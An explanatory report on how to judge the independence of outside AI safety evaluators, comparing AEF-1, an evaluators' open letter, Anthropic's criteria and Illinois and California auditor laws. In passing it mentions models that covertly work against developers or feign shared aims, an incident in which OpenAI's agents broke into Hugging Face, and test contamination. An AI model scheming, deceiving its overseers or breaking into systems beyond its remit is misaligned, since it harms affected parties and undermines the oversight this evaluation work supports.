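# How to tell whether participants in AI safety consortia and joint evaluations are independent

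## What independence means when several parties assess AI safety

Companies that build advanced AI systems increasingly let outside organisations test them, and often announce several at once. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four that would work on its internal models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The ITPro article *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* called them "four independent evaluators". A legislator, insurer or journalist who wants to rely on the results has to decide what "independent" means here and what, if anything, is gained by having four evaluators rather than one.

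Neither is easy to judge from the announcement. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. The four organisations also have different tasks. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what it should). METR will run two assessments centred on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, with OpenAI's own researchers as its "primary audience". The subjects overlap in places, but the four are not all answering the same question, so they cannot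 confirm each other's answers as four doctors reading the same scan could.

### First, second and third parties

The usual terms come from conformity assessment, the practice of checking products against standards. In a first-party assessment, the maker tests its own product, as when OpenAI tests an OpenAI model. A second party has an interest in the product but doesn't make it, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before buying it. A third party is neither maker nor customer. Some writers on AI auditing instead count any evaluator under contract to the developer as a second party. By that definition, most of the people who now test models from inside a company are not third parties.

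The term "third party" describes an organisation's position in an assessment, but not how independent it is. The evaluated company is the developer whose models or practices are under assessment. An evaluator is an organisation that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety practices. An evaluator is an *independent* third party only if the evaluated company neither controls it nor can reward or punish it for its findings. This definition is demanding because a company can reward a lenient evaluator without paying it, for example by inviting it back the next year.

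The industry uses the word "independent" more loosely, and in more than one sense. OpenAI, writing about external tests of GPT-5, applied it to open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asked that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, asked that AI companies not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and make no payment that depends on its findings. A testing firm that picks its own methods but earns half its income from the developer would be independent in OpenAI's sense but not in Anthropic's.

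### Two directions of independence

These definitions all concern the tie between an evaluator and the company it examines. When several organisations take part, the ties between participants also matter. A participant here is any organisation that appears as a member, signatory or assessor in a joint arrangement. An evaluator can be independent of the company but not of the other participants, or the reverse.

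Suppose a developer called Larkspur hires three testing firms and pays each a large yearly fee. The firms share no owners, staff, methods or other funders, and they never speak to each other. Last year, Larkspur dropped a fourth firm after a harsh report. The three firms are independent of one another but not of Larkspur.

Suppose instead that three charities test Larkspur's model. None has ever taken Larkspur's money or needs its goodwill. But a single foundation funds all three, two share a director, and all three use tests that one of them wrote. The charities are independent of Larkspur but hardly independent of each other, so a flaw that the tests miss will be missing from all three reports.

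Suppose three evaluators each miss a given flaw one time in five. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss it one time in 125. If the shared tests cause every miss, all three miss it one time in five, the same rate as a single evaluator. Readers can't tell from the published reports which case applies.

The two failures are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Larkspur's three hired firms have no ties to each other, but they all fear the same client, which pushes them towards the same kind of error. Assessors who depend on the company they evaluate therefore tend to lose their independence from each other too. Assessors with ties to each other don't necessarily depend on the company, though. Charities that share a funder and a director may judge Larkspur as strictly as anyone else would.

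Ties between evaluators get less attention than ties to the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter urges companies to work with several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints, and to let them publish where their conclusions differ, but its stated minimum for independence covers only ties to AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among the Forum's twelve members, many of which draw on the same group of charities and share board members. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was earlier a founding advisor at Transluce. METR and Transluce are two of OpenAI's four evaluators. A past advisory role is weak evidence that two organisations think alike, but readers can't weigh it if they are told only that there are four evaluators.

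### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if nothing improper influences its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the circumstances would believe that nothing improper does. In METR's version of the appearance test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down every possible conflict in full and then ask whether publishing the list would make a reasonable person outside METR trust the assessment materially less.

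In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. They added that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. The review may well have been independent in fact, but outsiders have only the word of METR, the reviewers' employer, and even an unused veto can affect what people choose to write. Clubic reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto under new terms with METR, which Anthropic had announced five days before the review came out. Whether METR is independent therefore depends on the engagement.

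An evaluator can also appear more independent than it is. Even with no shares, no fees and a clean contract, it may become less critical after months of working among the people it is judging, and a disclosure form would not show this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge, go to the Friday drinks, and almost become friends with the staff. In the same article, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

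Bak-Coleman gives the appearance of independence a great deal of weight on its own. He anticipates the objection that individual donors have given away their stakes and former employees have sold their shares, and answers that his concern is the structure and its legitimacy, whatever any one person intends. He does not show that a tie changed a published finding, which limits what his evidence can prove about independence in fact. Still, an outsider cannot observe an evaluator's judgement directly and has to rely on what is visible. When an evaluator fails the appearance test, it is sensible to trust the report less and examine its methods and data more closely. Rejecting the report would go too far, and barring every evaluator with any tie to the industry might leave nobody competent to do the work, since Krywko also found qualified auditors in short supply.

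### Control, affiliates and conflicts of interest

Control is the power to direct an organisation's decisions, through votes, board seats or a contract. A subsidiary is an organisation that another one controls. Two organisations are affiliates if one controls the other, or if the same third organisation controls both. All the organisations under one ultimate controller form a corporate group, which counts as one participant no matter how many of its companies sign.

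Names in announcements do not always show whether participants are separate. Anthropic lists Accenture, the consulting company, among its evaluators. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. A list compiled from both sources would count one participant twice.

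A conflict of interest is any tie that could bias a judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could bias it. The tie need not involve control, and having a conflict is a circumstance, not misconduct. Goodfire, for example, has received investment from a competitor of a company it assesses. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, a year and a half before Goodfire became an assessor at OpenAI. He also notes that the public announcements do not establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so there is no ground for calling the two affiliates. But if Anthropic still holds the stake, one of Goodfire's investors gains when OpenAI looks bad. That could bias Goodfire against OpenAI, whereas people who worry about captured evaluators usually expect them to favour the company they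 assess.

Past collaboration, like money, can create a conflict of interest. Apollo Research explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its assessment at OpenAI builds on earlier joint research with the company, including tests of OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own). That research gives Apollo Research knowledge a newcomer would lack, but also collaborators it may want to work with again.

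### Kinds of joint arrangement

"Several parties assessed this" can describe quite different set-ups, and each has its own weak side.

In an industry consortium, companies and other organizations work together on shared tasks, such as drafting guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 to help develop guidelines for AI testing and risk management, SC Magazine reported. Since the members included companies whose models need testing, belonging to the consortium doesn't show that an organization is independent of those companies. An evaluators' association, such as the AI Evaluator Forum, is made up of testers instead, so the ties between members deserve a closer look. The Forum has published its own standard for independent evaluation, AEF-1.

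A joint audit is one assessment for which two or more evaluators share responsibility. The closest recent example is the investigation after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. Two METR staff and a researcher from a second nonprofit worked on it together, spending six days on site by Mother Jones's count. OpenAI's November programme consists of four separate agreements, each with its own terms, so it is not a joint audit. In mutual testing, developers examine each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Neither company controls the other, but they have reasons to be harsh because they compete and reasons to be polite because both publish.

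An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access to its internal systems. CNA reports that six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of the company's own risk teams. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists, so anyone who adds the lists together will count it twice.

Governments also test AI systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until recently as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, lists ten members in its *Best Practice* guide: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France is a member both in its own right and as part of the European Union, so the count slightly overstates the number of separate parties. Public institutes answer to governments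 rather than shareholders. When the American institute extended its testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the institute had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the president's AI action plan.

### Autumn 2026

Most of the arrangements now in dispute date from a few weeks that autumn. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge the same day. By 19 September, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic had said that it would pay Accenture to embed evaluators, while conceding that pooled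 or government funding would be better. OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which Constantin described on 22 September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its signatories voluntarily agreed, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, from UA.News, lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic gave the METR team access on 15 October, and OpenAI named its four assessors a month later. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI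 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### The order of the checks

Without an agreed standard, a checker has to start by choosing a test of independence, either from the evaluators' published criteria or from the law, because the same organisation can pass one test and fail another. The next step is to find out who owns and controls the evaluator, which company registers often show. This alone can settle the question, since no contract makes a developer's own subsidiary independent of it. The checker can then look at who pays the evaluator, who picked it, and what jobs, shares and friendships tie its staff to either side. The terms of access and publication take the most effort to obtain, but they matter even for an evaluator with a clean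 record, because a company that can stop a report can make all the other checks irrelevant.

When several organisations take part, the checker also needs to know how they divided the work of a joint audit, or who may join and vote in a consortium. The checker can count the independent participants only at the end, because some participants may count as one if they have a common owner, and shared funders, staff and test methods reduce what each remaining participant adds.

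## Published criteria for independent AI evaluators

Several organisations have published criteria that a checker can use. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a detailed standard, AEF-1, and an open letter in September 2026. Anthropic has announced what it expects of the evaluators it admits, and an association of AI developers has described what its member firms want from outside assessments. All these criteria are voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who, without uniform rules, face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

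Whoever writes criteria for independent evaluators has an interest in the result. Developers gain if the label "independent" is easy to earn, and existing evaluators gain if the criteria fit them. The wording therefore deserves a close reading, especially for whether a clause forbids a tie to a developer or only requires the evaluator to disclose it. If disclosure is enough, anyone checking the evaluator's independence still has to decide whether the tie matters.

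### AEF-1 clause by clause

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work. Evaluators wrote much of the standard. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists it among the projects its staff contributed to. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biosecurity risks, helped develop the standard and has adopted it. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, another evaluator.

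**Control (section 2.2).** Bak-Coleman quotes this clause in a critique of 3 December 2026: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the evaluated company. The clause forbids such control outright, so disclosing it is not enough.

However, the wording covers only control that the company exercised. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer from earlier, holds 60% of the votes in a testing firm and has never cast them. Larkspur could argue that it "did not exercise" control. A checker should reject that argument, because managers who know that an owner can replace them don't need an order to do what it wants. Financial control is narrower than financial dependence. A firm that earns most of its income from Larkspur may take no instructions from it and still be unable to afford to lose it as a client.

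The standard in section 2.4 is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". According to Bak-Coleman, item 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to disclose any equity stake held in it by a competitor of the evaluated company. Under item 2.4(5), the evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the evaluated company or a direct competitor.

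These are disclosure rules. On its own, section 2.4 would let a current Larkspur employee help test Larkspur's model as long as the evaluator disclosed the job. Few readers would call that evaluation independent, but they would know about the employee's tie to Larkspur.

SecureBio goes further in applying the standard. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. When it works with for-profit firms, it either asks for the cost of running the assessment or takes no payment, and its public reports disclose which. Other evaluators that cite AEF-1 may not do the same.

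**Access.** SecureBio says that before a release, it assesses versions of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. It discloses which versions it had, and it states in its public report when its access was too limited to judge something relevant.

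Most of this consists of requests and disclosures because AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators, who can ask for an unfiltered model but can't make the company provide one. Even when an evaluator follows AEF-1, a checker still has to look up what access it got.

**Analysis and transparency.** SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but it has no authority to remove poor performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it indicates whether the gap materially affects its conclusions, which readers couldn't otherwise judge.

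The reports also list the tests SecureBio ran, the tools and settings it used, the results, and how long it had access. SecureBio itself chooses to withhold some material, such as information that could help somebody cause biological harm, so missing details are not always a sign of pressure from the company.

Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1 and protect the tests themselves. Even an evaluator with no ties to a company could produce a worthless score if the company had trained its model on the test. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A gap would suggest that the model had been exposed to some of the questions before. SecureBio also gives developers only summary results, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks.

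The AEF-1 checklist turns the standard's requirements into questions that a reader can get through in a few minutes. But the evaluator answers them about itself, and a truthful "No" rules out only the tie named in the question. Most of the published criticism of AEF-1 concerns ties that the checklist doesn't cover.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

After Bak-Coleman published his first article, on the ties among the Forum's members, some people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. In his second article, he reviewed the standard and concluded that it was full of loopholes.

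Bak-Coleman begins with a fable about a brother and sister who start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that nobody will invite him back if his report is harsh. He writes a favourable one and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

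The word "specific" matters because the general sentence in section 2.4 covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. An honest evaluator in the brother's position would have a lot to disclose under that sentence. The dispute is about how well a general duty to disclose works when no question prompts the disclosure, and the answer differs between loopholes.

**Past and future jobs.** Item 2.4(5) covers only current work, because it uses the word "simultaneously". Someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman is right about the text, and he shows that other fields routinely close this gap. The journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before submission.

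Two of Bak-Coleman's cases show that the general duty does not reliably catch what the checklist misses. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The general duty worked in that case, since Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosure section. In an earlier METR report that covered OpenAI, the checklist did not mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI. A question about employment in the past four years and any pending offers would have covered both cases.

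**Control by a competitor.** Section 2.2 mentions only the system provider. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaching that section, and the quoted text supports his reading. Item 2.4(3) would reveal a competitor's shareholding, such as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire if it still holds the stake, but the evaluation could still go ahead.

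Disclosure is a weak remedy when a company's rival controls the evaluator. Readers who know about the control can give the evaluator's harsh findings less weight, but they can't know how much less. Two companies that controlled each other's evaluators might also find it convenient to treat each other leniently. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise used in medicine. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant to a guideline. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The equivalent in AI evaluation might be to let a rival's partner supply evidence but not help decide the conclusions.

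Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. A rule that covered only shares held by spouses, partners and dependants would miss the sister in his fable, who holds her brother's old stake and is also offering him a job. The general duty works better for family than for past jobs, since few people would think a sister's fortune irrelevant. But a rule that covered every friend and former colleague would be hard to apply in a field this small. A workable question would explicitly cover siblings and parents, along with anyone else whose gain or loss the evaluator would personally care about.

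**Donors.** He also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In the fable, the father invests in the company and provides the evaluator's budget. The general duty may fail here even if the evaluator is honest, because a charity doesn't necessarily know what shares its donors own. Some evaluators have their own rules about donations. METR, for example, does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) or at their direction. That rule covers the most obvious case, but on its face it would not stop a donation from an early investor who never worked at the company.

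**Future access.** The last loophole, an evaluator's wish to be invited back, is the hardest to close. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and that Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic will therefore make that decision after seeing what SecureBio wrote. This may be only ordinary caution with a new partner, and nothing suggests that it has influenced SecureBio.

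Disclosing that an evaluator depends on a company for future invitations would do little good, since almost every evaluator that works with a company more than once has this tie. AEF-1 can't forbid the tie either, because the company can always withhold an invitation unless it gives up that power or a law removes it.

Bak-Coleman also complains that the standard ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest. By his count, nearly all of its 39 references are about AI and around a third are self-citations. He also points out that the policy medical journal editors use is about a page long, though a policy's length proves little. The missing look-back period is better evidence for his complaint, because someone who had read those older policies would likely have included one, and adding it would take one line.

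### The Forum's letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum addressed its letter to the companies, so it could ask for things that a standard for evaluators can't provide. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 about competitors of the company being evaluated. Its signatories say evaluators "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies", so an evaluator owned by OpenAI would fail even if it assessed only Anthropic. A minority shareholding is less clear, because a company can hold shares in an evaluator without owning or governing it. The signatories also want evaluators to mitigate their conflicts of interest as well as disclose them. Mitigating a conflict means reducing its effect, for example by taking the person with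 the job offer off the team.

The letter's signatories also argue that companies should not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 does not cover retaliation. The signatories ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can trust to continue after a bad report. These measures would remove most of a company's means of punishing an evaluator, but the company could still withdraw its invitation.

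Other conditions concern the work itself. Embedded evaluators should have the same level of access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should be able to speak to the board without anyone filtering what they say. They should be free to publish, subject to a time-limited redaction process that protects only a short list of interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

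The letter rules out "other significant commercial business" between an evaluator and AI companies. "Other" means other than the evaluation, so a firm that earned its entire income from evaluating Larkspur would not breach this condition, as long as its pay did not depend on its findings. The condition also does not cover joint research, because it applies only to commercial business. Clubic reports that some METR researchers work with Anthropic on other projects and can't see what the embedded METR team is doing. Such a barrier protects confidential information, but METR as an organisation still has to maintain both relationships.

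The letter also does not say how much business is "significant", so it is a poor pass-or-fail test, though it is a good statement of aims. The signatories seem to accept this, as they cite AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and add that such conditions should be increasingly standardised, codified and enforced.

### Anthropic's criteria of October 2026

When Anthropic admitted the METR team in October 2026, it set out four requirements for evaluators. Clubic lists them as expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

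The independence requirement bars evaluators from having a stake in the company or depending on it. It is stricter about shares than section 2.4 of AEF-1, which would only require an evaluator to disclose them. Accounts of the financial restriction differ. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives receiving funding as an example of what evaluators must not do, whereas Clubic refers to financial dependence.

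Accenture, which Anthropic has said it will pay, would fail a rule of "no funding" but could easily pass a rule of "no dependence", because losing Anthropic's fees would barely affect a consulting company of that size. A five-person nonprofit that received the same sum might fail both. The dependence reading fits what Anthropic does, and it makes some sense, since a client's hold over an evaluator comes from how badly the evaluator needs the money. But it favours large firms, which are also the most likely to want other work from the same client.

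Anthropic doesn't yet give everyone it calls an evaluator the freedom to publish. Reuters describes three tiers that the company is developing. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second and third tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first, so SecureBio's current review doesn't have the freedom that Anthropic lists as a requirement. Anyone checking the independence of an Anthropic evaluator therefore needs to know its tier.

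A company that writes its own criteria for evaluators also decides who meets them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks don't choose their examiners. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

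### Independent methods and levels of assurance

OpenAI calls outside teams "independent" when they choose their own methods, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also links independence to methods. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms' internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outside assessors can support both stages where the developer thinks it appropriate. They can confirm the company's claims, add "robust methodological independence", or supply expertise the company lacks.

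Methodological independence means that an outside team does more than repeat the developer's tests. A team that starts from scratch may find what the internal team overlooked, and evaluators do better not to share one set of tests for the same reason.

But the term describes only the testing methods. A Larkspur subsidiary that designed entirely new tests could be methodologically independent of Larkspur's internal team even if Larkspur decided whether to publish the results. When a developer describes an assessment as independent, a checker should ask whether the word refers to the methods or to the organisation, because evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

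Assessments also differ in depth. A proposed four-grade scale of AI Assurance Levels runs from AAL-1, for audits of a system within a fixed period, to AAL-4, for continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The scale's proponents define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. They think publishing more would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also believe that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

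A high level would not make up for a lack of independence, since an auditor whom the company can silence may spend a year inside it and tell the public nothing. Independence is also not enough if the assessment is shallow. An evaluator with no ties to Larkspur and only three days with its model can honestly report that it found no problem, but readers will learn little from that.

### Choosing among the criteria

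Suppose a testing firm called Fenwick earns 5% of its income from evaluating Larkspur's models and another 15% from advising Larkspur on computer security. A rival developer owns a fifth of Fenwick's shares but doesn't direct it. The head of Fenwick's test team left Larkspur six months ago.

Fenwick would probably pass section 2.2 of AEF-1, because Larkspur doesn't control it. It would have to disclose the rival's stake, but could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. It would probably fail the conditions in the Forum's letter, since 15% of a firm's income is hard to call insignificant. It would meet Anthropic's criteria unless a fifth of its income makes it dependent on Larkspur, and the rival's stake would not count.

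The letter's prohibitions are the best starting point for most purposes, because they cover every frontier company and can rule an evaluator out. A completed AEF-1 checklist adds facts that the letter provides no way to collect. Anyone using both should also ask about jobs in the past four years, pending offers, close relatives, major donors' holdings, and who decides whether the evaluator comes back. Legal definitions of an independent auditor settle some of these points more firmly, but only where a statute applies.

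In the table, methodological independence appears as the evaluator's choice of methods.

| Criterion | AEF-1 | September 2026 letter | Anthropic's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by the evaluated company | Forbids it (2.2) | Forbids owning or governing the evaluator | Forbid operational dependence |
| Control by a competitor | Requires disclosure of the competitor's stake (2.4(3)) | Forbids it if the competitor is a frontier AI company | Not among the four requirements |
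| Evaluator's shares in the evaluated company | Requires disclosure (2.4) | Requires disclosure and mitigation | Forbid them |
| Income from the evaluated company | Forbids financial control (2.2) | Forbids significant commercial business beyond the evaluation, and pay that depends on findings | Forbid financial dependence |
| Staff jobs | Requires disclosure of current jobs (2.4(5)); no specific question on past jobs or offers | Requires disclosure and mitigation of conflicts in general | Not among the four requirements |
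| Punishment for unwelcome findings | No specific question | Requires protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not among the four requirements |
| Choice of methods | Evaluator chooses | Protects reasonable choices from retaliation | Not among the four requirements |
| Control of the report | Evaluator controls analysis and writing | Requires full editorial control, with limited redactions | Require freedom to publish, but the first tier needs approval |
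| Access | Evaluator requests it and discloses what it got | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Extends to training and safeguards |

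## Legal tests of an independent auditor

A voluntary standard such as AEF-1 relies on evaluators to describe their ties honestly. A statute can add penalties and an official who investigates, but only for the audits it covers. Illinois was the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, notes that California's and New York's laws on those developers contain no such requirement. California has regulated the auditors instead.

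Audits under these state laws check whether a company has done what a statute or its own published safety plan requires. Many evaluators do different work, such as Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, which tests the model itself. A court might not call that an audit, so a checker has to ask whether a law covers the assessment before applying that law's test of independence.

### Illinois: a ban on financial interests

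Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Act requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first meets these criteria, a developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The audit covers the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks and the internal controls meant to make the plan work.

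As a test of independence, Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must also be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

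The ban covers a developer's stake in its auditor as well as an auditor's stake in the developer. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 was narrower on this point. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), quotes Anthropic as wanting evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, but the quoted passage does not mention the developer's interest in the evaluator. The proposal was stricter about staff, since it would require the individuals doing the review to be free of major conflicts.

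The Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares surely count, but a consulting contract may not, because the act lets a developer pay a third party "for its services" without limiting those services to the audit. It is also unclear whether the ban covers affiliates. The act defines "affiliate" and uses the term to calculate a developer's revenue, but the ban mentions only the developer and the auditor. If Larkspur's parent company owned 30% of an auditor, a court would have to decide whether Larkspur itself had an interest in the auditor.

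Illinois relies on disclosure to deal with personal ties. The audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. Someone who left Larkspur last month could therefore help audit it, as long as the report disclosed the old job. The developer publishes the report and may redact it only for reasons such as trade secrets, security or a legal duty. It would struggle to justify removing the list of conflicts on those grounds.

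Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act. According to Levi and colleagues, the developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer therefore has good reason to ask its auditor about shareholdings. An auditor that lies in reply has less to fear from the act, though its client might sue it.

### California: a register of auditors

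California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". Both laws concern a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor.

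AB 1405 has the more exact test. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit from 1 January 2029 must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A registered auditor must turn down an audit if it has any interest or relationship "that would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest.

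More specific prohibitions follow:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the company.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while the audit is going on.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a position with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

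The rule on job talks is stricter than AEF-1. In a covered audit, the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have had to stop the talks or leave the audit, because disclosing them would not have been enough.

But the rule applies only until the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban. The remaining cooling-off period (the time that must pass between working for one side and working for the other) applies only to people who move from the company to the auditor. In Bak-Coleman's fable, the sister could offer her brother the job the morning after he signed his report. An auditor who expects such an offer has the same reason to be lenient as one who already has it, so dropping the ban weakened the law considerably.

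AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, investigates complaints against them. Two registered auditors could therefore examine the same company under different rules. The accountants' rules are not necessarily weaker, but anyone checking an auditor's independence needs to know which set applies.

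Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency must give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem before removing it. Removal is a serious threat to a specialist firm, because an unregistered firm can't sell covered audits.

### California: independent verification organizations

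SB 813 is looser because the agency has yet to write its criteria for designating an independent verification organization, which it must publish by 1 January 2028. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists what the agency must consider. An applicant should have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses or that company's affiliates, and should reach its conclusions free from the company's control. It may accept payment at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.

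The clause on dependence doesn't mention money. The agency must separately consider whether an applicant ensures that financial relationships don't affect its judgement, so the statute allows these relationships if the applicant manages them. Under that wording, a firm that earned 80% of its income from Larkspur could still qualify if it had a convincing policy. The agency could rule this out in its criteria.

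BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that SB 813 contains few objective minimum qualifications. Its members may have to pay for audits, and it also questioned whether California needed the scheme, but the bill's text supports its objection. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the bill's sponsor, Fathom, describes a similar gap across the field, which lacks shared definitions of independence and conflict of interest. In it, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that paid auditors will always look partial, so someone outside the relationship has to check them. State designation is one way to do that if the agency's criteria are strict enough.

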